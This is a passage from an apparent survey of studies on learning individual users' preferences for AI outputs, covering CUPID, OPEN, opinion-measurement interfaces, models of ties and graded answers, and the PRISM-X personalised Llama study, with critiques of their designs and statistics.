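Whenever the program chose a question in this test, it looked up the label that the participant had given anywhere from minutes to months into an earlier project, instead of asking them live. Replaying stored answers lets researchers try many methods on the same people, but those people were judging hundreds of screens and had time to settle on a standard, whereas a new user answers the first eight questions without that experience. Replay also can't show whether anyone would like the screens that the program goes on to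 choose.

### Twelve new participants

The researchers therefore ran a live study with 12 new people, all of whom had professional design experience, according to the earlier version of the paper. Each participant first wrote a description of the interfaces they liked (median 28 words), then answered eight comparisons chosen based on their previous answers. After waiting 10 to 15 minutes, they compared newly generated screens for 20 descriptions that weren't in the original dataset.

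GPT-5.2 generated all the screens, and the study compared four ways of producing one:

- generating it without any information about the user
- generating it with the user's written description in the prompt
- generating 16 candidates with that description and having GPT-5.2 pick the one that suited it best
- having the preference program pick from the same 16 candidates, using the eight answers

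Participants compared each method's screen with each of the others, for up to 120 comparisons. The win rates were 41.3%, 47.5%, 50.9% and 60.4%, in the order above. Each rate is an average over three opponents, so it isn't directly comparable with a win rate against a single baseline. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, the preference program came first 96.8% of the time.

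The comparison between the last two methods is the fairest, because both chose from the same candidates. They picked the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases. The preference program did better on 12 of the 20 descriptions, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence that the paper's method beats GPT-5.2's picks is therefore weaker than the overall ranking suggests.

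The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the newcomers' pairwise answers. Their study can't establish this because it didn't include a version of the preference program without those answers. That version would have picked the screen that suited the 20 earlier users on average. In the replay test it was nearly as accurate as the version with eight answers, so it might also have beaten GPT-5.2's picks. A one-point gain in accuracy could still matter more when choosing among 16 candidates than between two, so the answers' effect is worth testing live. The study could have tested it without adding any comparisons by replacing the first of the four methods with the no-answer version.

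It is also unclear whether eight is the right number of questions outside a paid study. The researchers estimate that answering eight takes two to three minutes, but they don't know how many people would do so in everyday use. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Elicitive User Interfaces* that reactions to being asked for preferences varied more between users than between tasks, and that users developed consistent preferences about how a system should ask. A fixed set of eight may therefore be too many for some people and too few for others.

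## CUPID: two adaptive systems compared by the same person

CUPID (Cost-aware User-centric Preference Identification and Discovery) looks for a language model that a person will keep using, instead of choosing individual answers or screens. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) gives the example of a small medical practice that needs one model for medicine, finances and insurance paperwork. The staff may not know which of dozens of models suits them, or be able to describe what they want, but they can say which of two responses they prefer.

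It is uncertain how much people gain from having their own model. Fradkin and colleagues simulated this with ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Giving each user the model that best fitted their tastes had a calculated win rate of 55% against giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the program had to learn their tastes from choices between randomly paired models, the rate was 51% after ten choices and 53% after 40. Keeping Gemini 2.5 Pro and describing the user's known tastes in the prompt did better, at 68%, although extra links in the answers produced much of that gain. So switching models is probably not the best way to change the style of an answer. It makes more sense when the user also cares about price, speed or supported features, which a prompt can't change.

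### Promising models and little-tested ones

CUPID estimates the utility of every model in the pool, meaning its value to this person, and a standard deviation for the uncertainty in each estimate. Like the best method in the mini-golf study, it uses a Gaussian process, so a choice involving one model also changes the estimates for similar models.

People may not know what they are looking for, so CUPID estimates the utilities separately under several hidden objectives. It also keeps a belief about how much each objective matters, as a set of weights that add up to 100%. An objective might loosely correspond to "cheap" or "detailed", but it needn't have any meaning that a person could name. Each model then gets a score:

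score = sum over objectives of [belief × (estimated utility + 1.5 × standard deviation)]

The two models with the highest scores answer the next prompt. This is an upper confidence bound rule, which ranks models by how good they could plausibly turn out to be, so a model can score well because it looks promising or because CUPID knows little about it. Suppose the belief is 60% for objective 1 and 40% for objective 2, and the pool has three models (the numbers are invented):

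| Model | Utility, objective 1 | Utility, objective 2 | Weighted utility | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.73 |

X looks best so far, but Y has the highest score because its estimate is so uncertain, so the person sees answers from both. If they pick X's answer, CUPID raises its estimate for X, lowers the one for Y and updates its belief about the objectives. If the choice had a 70% chance under objective 1 and a 36% chance under objective 2, the belief in objective 1 rises from 60% to 74%, because 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.36) = 0.74.

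One choice is weak evidence about a whole model. Fradkin and colleagues had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, and calculated how much the average user would value each answer. Repeated answers by the same model to the same prompt varied in value (a standard deviation of 0.56) about as much as a model's relative advantage varied between prompts (0.54). Both kinds of variation are noise for CUPID, which is meant to find a model that suits the person across many prompts. In a short session, a model could win because it happened to give one good answer.

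### Prices and written feedback

The user sets a budget and a maximum number of rounds, which together give a target for spending per round. When a round costs more than the target, CUPID raises a penalty rate. It multiplies this rate by each model's price and subtracts the result from that model's score. If spending stays low, the rate falls back to zero.

The simulations had a budget of five cents for ten rounds, or about half a cent per round. With the published settings, a round that cost 1.5 cents would raise the rate by 0.005. GPT-4's listed prices for a million tokens of input and output add up to $90, so GPT-4 would lose 0.45 points before any further scaling, enough to drop model Y behind model Z in the example. GPT-5 nano, at $0.45, would lose almost nothing. The penalty slows spending but doesn't cap it, and CUPID's average cost exceeded five cents in three of the four simulated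 setups.

Users can also write a comment, such as a request for something cheaper. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads the comment alongside a table of the models' properties and marks the models that fit. CUPID adds a bonus to their scores for the next round. Comments matter most at the start, when every model has the same estimated utility and uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask the user for an initial direction, so CUPID doesn't rely on pairwise comparisons alone.

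### A session with Systems A and B

The researchers compared CUPID with LMA, which is based on how Arena chooses models for its visitors to compare. LMA fits Bradley-Terry scores to one participant's choices, favours models with high scores or few comparisons so far, and tends to pair models of similar strength. It ignores price, and its published procedure has no step that uses written comments.

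Participants knew the two systems only as System A and System B. In each round they wrote one prompt, which went to both systems. Each system showed answers from two models, and participants chose the better answer from each pair and could leave a separate comment for each system. These rounds produced the training comparisons, and each system used only its own to decide which models to show next.

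When the rounds or the budget ran out, each system selected a final model. Participants then wrote new prompts for the evaluation and saw the two final models' answers side by side. They rated each model from 1 to 5 on quality and on budget compliance instead of choosing between them. The researchers counted a win for CUPID when its model got the higher rating and a draw when the ratings were equal.

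CUPID lets participants write the prompts, which avoids the weakness of UserAlign's assigned questions. But this means CUPID can choose the models and not the question. If a participant asks for the capital of France, nearly every model will give the same answer, and the participant's choice will reveal almost nothing about their preferences. PReF could avoid this because it selected both the question and the answers.

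The study had four setups, with different people in each:

- **H1:** 14 people received two to four explicit requirements and could see the models' specifications in every round.
- **H2:** 12 people chose a domain, such as mathematics, and looked for a model suited to it.
- **H3:** 15 people followed their own preferences, without telling the researchers' program what these were in advance.
- **H4:** ten people did the same with image models.

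### Lower costs and an uncertain difference in quality

In the 41 text sessions, CUPID's final model won on quality in 41.5%, drew in 19.5% and lost in 39.0% (p = 0.805). On budget compliance, it won in 56.1%, drew in 31.7% and lost in 12.2% (p = 0.001). The table gives the number of wins, draws and losses, while the p-values come from a test that also accounts for the size of the rating differences.

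| Setup | People | Quality: won–drew–lost | p | Budget: won–drew–lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, explicit requirements | 14 | 5–1–8 | 0.537 | 7–6–1 | 0.031 |
| H2, chosen domain | 12 | 2–4–6 | 0.289 | 7–3–2 | 0.180 |
| H3, own preferences | 15 | 10–3–2 | 0.058 | 9–4–2 | 0.033 |
| All text | 41 | 17–8–16 | 0.805 | 23–13–5 | 0.001 |
| H4, images | 10 | 5–4–1 | 0.406 | 7–2–1 | 0.047 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that CUPID's models were of comparable or even better quality at lower cost. The cost saving is convincing, but 41 sessions are too few to establish comparable quality. Counting draws as half-wins, CUPID won 51% of the text sessions, with an approximate 95% interval from 37% to 65%, so either system could be clearly better.

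They also report that CUPID's advantage grew as the objectives became harder to state, from H1 to H4. The quality ratings don't follow that order, since CUPID had its fewest wins in H2 and did better in H3 than in H4. In the text study, CUPID won ten sessions and lost two when people followed their own preferences, but won seven and lost 14 in the other two setups. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time, ignoring draws. That calculation groups the setups after the fact, and the participants may have differed in other ways, so a new study with random assignment is needed to test the difference. It is still the most interesting result in the paper, because CUPID is meant for people with vague preferences.

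### What using the same person controls for

Each participant rated both final models, whereas the UserAlign study assigned different people to different methods. Having each person rate both removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. For example, a lenient participant who gives 5 and 4 and a strict one who gives 3 and 2 both prefer the first model by one point. The two systems also received the same prompts, so neither had easier questions. With only 51 people, comparing separate groups would have been much less precise.

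The two systems choose their models separately, but the two halves of a session can still affect each other because both searches depend on a participant who sees all the answers. An excellent answer from System B may change what the participant looks for in System A, or prompt a comment there. If System A does badly on a maths problem, the participant may write another one, which both systems then have to answer.

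Running both systems at once is also demanding for participants. They read four answers and made two choices per round, which would add up to 40 answers and 20 choices over ten rounds. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling texts by sentiment and found that the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in later ones, most consistently for two of them. This may be a sign that people tire during longer tasks, though three people doing a different task are thin evidence. In the CUPID study, tiredness would probably affect both systems and make a real difference in quality harder to detect.

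Participants judged only two of the six possible pairs among the four answers, one pair from each system. Occasionally asking them to choose between the two systems' current favourites would also have shown how quickly one overtook the other.

A larger gap in the design is the lack of a baseline model that is the same for every participant. Both systems adapted to the participant, so the study can't show that either search was worthwhile. Most participants might have been just as happy with one popular model and no comparisons. Including a baseline as a third final model would have tested this, though it would have required one more answer per evaluation prompt.

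The comparison with LMA also changes several things at once, because CUPID factors in prices, uses comments and chooses models by a different rule. In simulation, adding a cost penalty to LMA reduced its costs by 9% to 29%, and it found a suitable model at least as often as before. CUPID was still cheaper in three of the four setups, but the modified LMA would have been a fairer baseline in the human study, especially on budget.

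### Costs on the screen before the ratings

Before giving their ratings, participants saw how much each system had spent, how many rounds it had used and details of its final model. Their budget ratings therefore partly reflected the displayed cost. On that scale, 3 meant "Just right" and 5 meant "Very efficient cost-wise", so a system that spent less was likely to get a higher rating. The result confirms that people noticed the savings, but it doesn't show that they would accept a worse answer to save money. Also, the displayed cost was for the search, while the price of the chosen model matters more to someone who will use it for months.

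More seriously, this information may have affected the quality ratings. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a small, energy-efficient language model and a large one. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, which the researchers attribute to a placebo effect. But because people picked their own model, the two groups may have differed from the start. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) avoids this problem by having the same people solve word puzzles with and without an AI that supposedly adapted to them. No adaptation took place in either case, yet participants rated performance more highly when they believed the AI was adapting. Their error rates didn't change significantly.

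The bias in the CUPID study could go in either direction. Participants might assume that a cheaper model is worse and rate CUPID lower, or the low cost might make them rate it more generously. Nguyen and colleagues say that model identities stayed hidden throughout, so the details may not have included names, but a price alone can suggest how powerful a model is. Arena is stricter because, according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names appear don't count towards its rankings. The researchers could have avoided the problem by collecting the quality ratings before showing the costs.

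### Young volunteers from the researchers' networks

The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional and academic networks. Their average age was 22, about 90% of the text group had a degree, and everyone in the group asked about their field named computing. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova et al., 2026) found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement about models, and that a model's rank could change substantially between age groups. However, *The State of HUMAINE*, a later Prolific report from the same project, estimates that demographics explain about 1% of people's judgments. Both can be true, because a small average difference between age groups can reorder models of similar quality even if people of the same age disagree far more with each other. Older participants might therefore have ended up with different models, but it is less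 clear that including them would have changed the comparison between CUPID and LMA.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that CUPID makes up for a lack of expertise. Participants less familiar with AI gave CUPID's models average quality ratings of about 3.6 to 3.7, while more familiar participants gave LMA's models between 3.2 and 4.0. But this compares different people rating different systems, and the less familiar participants may just be easier to please. The study already had the data to test this better, by checking whether the gap between the same person's ratings of CUPID's and LMA's models was larger among less familiar participants.

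## Changing the form of the question

In most of the studies so far, participants could only answer by picking one of two outputs. Two experiments gave different groups different kinds of question. One compared pairwise choices with written answers, and the other with ratings and rankings.

### Pairs chosen by a formula and worded by GPT-4

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tried to predict which news articles a person would rather read. Their method, OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), first asks GPT-4 for ten topics that might affect the choice, such as politics or food, in order of likely importance. OPEN uses these topics as features and considers a wider range of user weights for those at the top of the list than for those at the bottom.

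Each option in a question combines two of the ten topics, which makes 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. The program picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, the measure the interface study also used. GPT-4 then turns the pair into a readable question and invents an example article for each option. A participant might choose between an article on science and cooking and one on sport and politics.

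The program keeps many guesses at the person's weights. After each answer, it draws new guesses close to the ones that fit best, then chooses the next pair. It predicts a choice between two real articles by having GPT-4 score both on the ten topics and applying the weights to those scores.

The participants were English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices between New York Times articles, based on the headlines and opening lines. Everyone saw the same 15 pairs, which the researchers held out from the estimate. Different people took part in each of six conditions:

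| Questions | Who predicted the choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's pairs | OPEN | 44 |
| GPT-4's own pairs | OPEN | 48 |
| OPEN's pairs as bare lists of numbers | OPEN | 39 |
| OPEN's pairs | GPT-4 | 44 |
| GPT-4's own pairs | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4's open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 39 |

After every answer, the researchers measured how much prediction accuracy had risen since the start, then added up these gains. A method that improves early therefore scores higher than one that reaches the same accuracy later. But the score doesn't show how many of the 15 choices a method could predict by the end, which matters more if someone will use the result for months.

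### Better questions or better arithmetic?

OPEN's questions combined with its own predictions scored highest. When OPEN made the predictions, its questions also did better than the pairs GPT-4 wrote, which supports choosing pairs by expected information gain. The wording also mattered, as participants who had to interpret the bare lists of numbers did much worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

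The comparison with open-ended questions is harder to interpret. OPEN's predictor can only use pairwise choices, so GPT-4 made the predictions for people who answered in their own words. When GPT-4 made the predictions for everyone, open-ended questions did far better than either kind of pair, so the experiment favours written answers as a form of question. OPEN did better overall because its arithmetic predicted preferences from the choices much more accurately than GPT-4 did.

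That weakness may be limited to an older model. In Ellis and Huang's lottery study, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted slightly better from choices than from written instructions. The two tasks are very different, but the OPEN experiment is worth repeating with a current model before concluding that choices need a separate statistical program.

Participants reported similar mental demand in every group, including the one with open-ended questions. But everyone worked for five minutes, so this doesn't show which method would take less time to reach a given accuracy. Some participants found the open-ended questions repetitive, and a better interviewer than GPT-4 might have learned more about their preferences.

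Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten topics by importance. These rankings predicted choices less well than OPEN's learned weights did. A ranking can show that someone puts science above sport but not by how much, and the size of that gap matters when each article touches on several topics.

The open-ended questions probably worked better because of the choice of domain. Most people know whether they like reading about sport and can say so in a sentence. They may find it much harder to describe the tone they want in a cover letter.

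### Six ways to give an opinion

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested more forms of answer. They wrote the paper in 2022 but only published it in October 2026. Human-in-the-loop optimisation means that a program searches for the best settings by repeatedly asking a person to judge the results. Half of the 360 Prolific participants worked on summaries of three news articles, and the other half on the colours of three photographs. In each task, 30 people used each of these interfaces:

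- a slider for rating one item at a time
- a choice between two items, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several items
- a ranking of several items, without ties
- a ranking of several items, with ties allowed
- a labelled ranking, which also allowed ties and ran from "terrible" to "excellent", so an item's position showed how good it was as well as its rank

Every interface also had an "I don't know" option.

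The program could adjust five settings for the photographs, such as brightness and tint, and four for the summaries, which controlled the length and randomness of the output from BART, a small language model. In the first four rounds, the program sampled a spread of settings. After that, it used the participant's answers to choose new ones, and the participant could stop when satisfied or continue for up to 20 rounds.

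Participants finished a round faster with two items than with a list, but a list covers more items. For summaries, the time per item was about the same for pairs and for the ranking with ties (p = 0.70). The paper's text reports the same for photographs, but its statistics show a significant difference. Rating one item at a time took more rounds than choosing between two, while pairs and the labelled ranking took a similar number. The study excluded 275 of its 635 recruits, some for answering too quickly, which could distort the comparison of decision times.

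Participants declared more ties in lists than in pairs. For summaries, the fitted model implies about four times as many ties with the labelled ranking as with pairs. But four items form six pairs, so a list gives people more chances to declare one, and the higher count doesn't show that they were more willing to. Comparing the two rankings that allowed ties is fairer. The labelled ranking produced about twice as many as the other, probably because two items could deserve the same label.

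Participants who ranked summaries and could not declare a tie answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. For photographs, they did so about twice as often, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people who see no difference seem to use any option that lets them avoid stating a preference. A study without such an option records their indifference as a preference.

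### Did the richer answers lead to better results?

Ou and colleagues conclude that the labelled ranking gave the best results in both tasks. They rely mainly on a score, which is only the program's estimate, based on people's answers, of how much they liked the items. For photographs, this score was higher with the labelled ranking than with pairs or the other rankings. For summaries, the published statistics show a higher score for pairs, and no significant difference between the labelled ranking and the others. The score also came from a different kind of answer in each group, and neither result shows that anyone ended up with a better summary or photograph.

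Participants' satisfaction is more direct evidence, and it didn't differ significantly between pairs and the labelled ranking in either task. The paper also concludes that lists satisfied people more than pairs did, but its figures conflict. For summaries, the text gives an average satisfaction of 74 out of 100 for the ranking with ties and 64 for pairs, but the statistical model implies 59 for the ranking with ties and 69 for pairs.

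The program discarded all ties and "I don't know" answers because its method could not represent them. The experiment therefore shows how people use these options, but not how much a program could learn from them.

The summary task resembles judging a chatbot's responses because people read different texts about the same material. However, everyone had the same goal of shortening the article as much as possible while keeping its meaning. The texts differed only because of four settings on a weak model, whereas answers from current assistants can differ in tone, structure and content. The photographs left more room for personal taste, but people can look over several in seconds, while reading several long answers could take minutes. The study also had no evaluation comparisons against a baseline, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to an interface than of personalisation.

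### What a forced choice hides

Ties are common when people can declare them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants called the two responses "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18%). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Arena were most frequent between closely matched models, where the typical rate was 21%. A tie is therefore evidence that two outputs are close.

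Suppose Maya likes bullet points and paragraphs equally. A program shows her three pairs of answers that differ only in format, and she has to choose one from each pair. If she picks at random, there is a 25% chance that she picks the same format all three times. If that format is bullet points, her choices look the same as those of someone who always wants them, and the program gives bullet points a positive weight. UserAlign would rule out some of the possible weights after just one random pick.

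If Maya could answer "about the same" three times, the program could infer that the format hardly matters to her and ask about something else. If she had to pick one each time, her picks would eventually even out, but that could take more comparisons than a short session allows. PReF let people choose "neither", which at least separates such cases from real preferences.

Being unable to decide between two answers is different from finding them equally good. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes incomparable options from roughly equivalent ones. Maya might not know how to weigh an accurate but dull answer against a lively but vague one, even though she cares about both qualities. If the program records this as a tie, it will infer that the two qualities balance out, which she never said. A separate "I don't know" option avoids the problem, provided that people don't use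 it for ordinary ties.

### Using ties, grades and rankings

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie, but a simple extension, the Rao-Kupper model, adds a threshold α. The larger the threshold, the further ahead one output must be before the person is likely to name a winner. With d for the difference between the scores of A and B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − α)))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + α))

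P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

A tie is most likely when d is zero, so each recorded tie pulls the two estimated scores together. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, used this model to train language models on translation and summarising. Adding nearly equal pairs to the training data as if each had a clear winner made the results worse, but labelling the same pairs as ties and using the extended model avoided this decline. Automatic scores identified the ties, though, so the experiment supports the calculation but doesn't show that people's own ties are as informative.

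Graded answers work in the same way with more thresholds. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use a model in which five possible answers need four thresholds, and the program learns these from the data. With invented thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, the probabilities are:

| Answer | A and B have equal scores | A leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 5% | 27% |
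| A slightly better | 22% | 46% |
| About the same | 46% | 22% |
| B slightly better | 22% | 4% |
| B much better | 5% | 1% |

An answer of "A much better" is good evidence that A is ahead, because it is nearly six times as likely when A leads by 2 as when the scores are equal. A forced choice of A is weaker evidence, because it is only about 1.8 times as likely when A leads by 2 (88%) as when the scores are equal (50%).

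Earlier methods gave each grade a fixed value, for example by counting the strongest preferences three times as much as the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are arbitrary, and learning the thresholds avoids this problem. But people use the same scale very differently, as they did with the four-point labels in the interface study, and a dozen answers are too few to estimate one person's four thresholds. A program would probably have to start with thresholds learned from earlier users and adjust them slowly.

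Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove that reducing graded answers to plain choices can recover the true ranking of items more accurately, and they report supporting results on film ratings. However, their proof assumes that someone who prefers A to B is equally likely to call A "much better" whether it is much better or only slightly better than B. Under this assumption, the grades add only noise, so we should expect removing them to help.

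Real grades seem to contain more information than that, judging by the repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and by Peng and colleagues' models of individual designers. Xu and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to add up grades as if they were exact measurements.

A ranking provides more information still. Four items have 24 possible orders, so one ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual extension, the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the items, then from the rest, and so on. A program can also split a ranking of four into six pairwise choices, but it shouldn't treat them as six independent answers, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

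### Choices or sentences?

A choice between two options can be quick. In *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people answered questions to help a program find a particular object. The median response time was 2.69 seconds for questions with two possible answers and 9.25 seconds for open-ended ones, and all 20 preferred the two-answer format. Most of the open-ended answers were three words or fewer, so an open question doesn't guarantee a detailed answer. But these people already knew which object they wanted, whereas someone comparing two model responses has to read both before choosing.

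Pairwise comparison can be the more tiring method when the options take a long time to examine. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot and gave their preferences in several ways. Commenting in their own words took about six minutes. Comparing every pair of settings would have required 153 choices, and participants completed only about 41 before a 30-minute limit. They also found the comparisons more demanding than commenting. However, a program that actively selects pairs wouldn't ask about all of them, and ten comparisons at the same pace would take about seven minutes, close to the time for spoken or written comments.

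Another advantage of choices is that people can make them without knowing how to describe their taste. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that one written message can be worth more than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons when a program is searching for the best settings, but its decision-maker was a language model with an exact description of the preferences it was supposed to have. A person might struggle to explain why one paragraph sounds better than another, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what a written message can achieve.

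The best argument for written answers is that people can use them to give reasons. If Maya rejects a recipe, her choice doesn't show whether she dislikes the length, the tone or the walnuts. If she writes "I'm allergic to nuts", the reason is clear. Her choices might never reveal the allergy if the features don't include nuts, or if every recipe in the pool contains them.

A program could get some of both benefits by asking for a choice and then an optional reason. CUPID did this, but the human study didn't isolate what the comments added. Researchers could test this by giving one group only choices, another choices with optional reasons, and a third open-ended questions, all for the same amount of time. The same current model would then use each person's answers to write responses to new questions, and participants would compare these with a baseline. Neither OPEN nor the study by Ou and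 colleagues included that last step.

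## PRISM-X: testing personalised models two years later

In *PRISM-X*, 530 people talked to a model fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings and to a pooled-preference model fine-tuned on everyone's, without knowing which was which. Nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the pooled ratings rather than the individual's own. FSPO's human study could not separate the two because it did not include a pooled model.

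### Ratings collected in 2023

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) collected the ratings in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Each person filled in a survey, described in their own words how an AI model should behave, and then had six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial.

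Participants opened each conversation with a message that went to up to four models from a set of 21. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each further message, and participants rated both.

Kirk and colleagues chose ratings partly because researchers can convert them to rankings but can't do the reverse. If someone gives four replies 80, 60, 55 and 20, the scores imply six pairwise choices. The conversion also removes differences in how generous people are. *PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM users' average ratings for each of the 21 models had a standard deviation of more than 13 points between users. Differences in generosity probably explain some of this variation.

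PRISM-X trained its models on examples containing a message, a preferred reply, a rejected reply and the rater's identity. It doesn't specify which of the possible pairs it included. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which uses PRISM for a different method, takes every pair of replies to the same message. By that rule, PRISM would provide up to about 45 pairs per person, including 13 between replies from the same model. *EXACT* (2026) gives an average of only 19.5 comparisons per person, or roughly one per message, with as few as ten for some people, so there is little evidence about any one person by either count.

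### Four versions of Llama

Each participant in 2025 talked to four models:

- a generic model, which was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it
- a pooled-preference model, which was the same Llama after further training on all the PRISM pairs together
- an individual model, which was the same Llama after training on the same pairs, but with information about who had made each choice
- a prompted model, which was a Llama without further training whose instructions contained a description of the participant

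The prompted model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters. Its prompt described the participant using either basic demographic facts, such as age and employment, or those facts plus the participant's own 2023 statement and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their old conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations. They instructed every model to keep its replies to around 50 words.

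### A user embedding in ten weights

The individual model uses a method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. The individual model also receives ten extra lists, called the user embedding, at the start of the prompt. These lists don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them to make the model more likely to write what the user preferred.

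Learning ten long lists separately for each person would take far more data than PRISM contains. So the program learns ten shared components, each a complete set of lists, and gives each person ten weights for mixing them. If one component made replies blunter and another made them warmer, someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would get mostly blunt replies, though the real components have no such labels. The weights resemble PReF's user weights, but they directly affect how the model writes a reply instead of scoring finished ones.

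The training rule gives equal importance to the individual and to people in general:

loss = −½ log σ(½ h₁) − ½ log σ(½ h₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

As in FSPO, h measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The program calculates h₁ with the person's own embedding and h₂ with a generic embedding that everyone shares. Suppose Maya rejects a chatty reply, though most people like chatty replies. Training on her choice makes chatty replies less likely under both embeddings, but under the generic one, other people's choices outweigh hers.

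The pooled model is trained with ordinary DPO, which has one term and no embedding. Li and colleagues prove that pooled training amounts to majority voting when many people judge the same pair, because the estimated chance of preferring a reply equals the share of people who chose it. PRISM has few such pairs because participants wrote their own messages. A pooled model can therefore learn that people who ask about religion like one style and people who ask for recipes like another, which lets it adapt to some differences between people without knowing who is asking.

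A new user has no embedding of their own and gets the generic one, so PRISM-X had to bring back participants from the original study, whereas PReF and FSPO could recruit new participants.

### The session

The 530 participants, from 52 countries, returned in September 2025. Their new conversations served as held-out data for testing whether what the model had learned from someone in 2023 still suited them almost two years later. Sessions took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour.

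Each session had four rounds in random order. Three repeated the original conversation types, and one was a new type about emotional wellbeing. The researchers randomised the models' positions on the screen and assigned fresh labels such as "Model A" in each round, so participants couldn't carry over an opinion about a label.

A round began with one message from the participant, and all four models replied to it. The participant picked the reply they liked most and, separately, the one that felt most personalised. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because all four models had received identical input.

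Participants then continued all four conversations side by side for at least two minutes. They chose how much attention to give each model, and typically sent each one about three messages. Afterwards they ranked the models by preference and rated each from 0 to 100 on how much they liked the conversation, how engaging it was and how likely the model was to know their preferences.

Finally, participants bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. They read that the researchers would pick one model at random and sell subscriptions to it at cost price to anyone who had bid at least that much. The bid determines whether someone buys but not what they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to them. The researchers explained at the end that they couldn't provide subscriptions.

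### Fine-tuning helped and describing the user did not

The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first reply, and how it did after the full conversations compared with the generic model.

| Model | First reply preferred | Rating | Rating for seeming personalised | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +7.0 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +5.5 | +$0.33 |
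| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −3.9 | −$0.22 |

The order was the same on every measure, and both fine-tuned models clearly outperformed the generic one. This also held for conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject that the PRISM conversation types didn't specifically require.

Participants were poor judges of whether a model had information about them. They found the pooled model more personalised than the generic one, although neither had any such information. The prompted model did, but it seemed the least personalised of all. In 79% of first-reply choices, the reply that felt most personalised was also the one the participant liked most, so participants may have taken "personalised" to mean little more than "good".

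The prompted model's poor result seems to come mostly from using the larger Llama. The researchers call the differences between its four versions minimal, but participants rated the 70-billion-parameter versions six points lower than the 8-billion ones, a bigger gap than the individual model's advantage over the generic model. If about equal numbers of participants rated each size, the smaller versions would have scored less than a point below the generic model. Describing the user to the same Llama therefore seems to have made little difference.

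The descriptions may not have been much use either. The appendix prints GPT-4o's profile of a retired man in his late fifties or early sixties, who reportedly likes informative, concise and factual replies in a respectful tone. Many people would like such replies. Asking for concise replies may have hurt, because participants tended to prefer longer ones. The researchers say prompting probably works better with frontier models. Their result is also weak evidence about assistants that now use stored memories.

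### Individual against pooled

Both the individual and pooled models had learned what PRISM participants like in general, but only the individual model had also learned something about the person using it. Both started from the same Llama model, learned from the same pairs with the same settings and had the same instructions, so comparing them measures individual adaptation much better than comparing the individual model with the generic one.

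After full conversations, participants rated the individual model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one (95% interval about 0.1 to 2.8; p = 0.035 after correction for multiple comparisons). Even a 2.8-point difference is small, given that one person's ratings typically varied by about 22 points from conversation to conversation.

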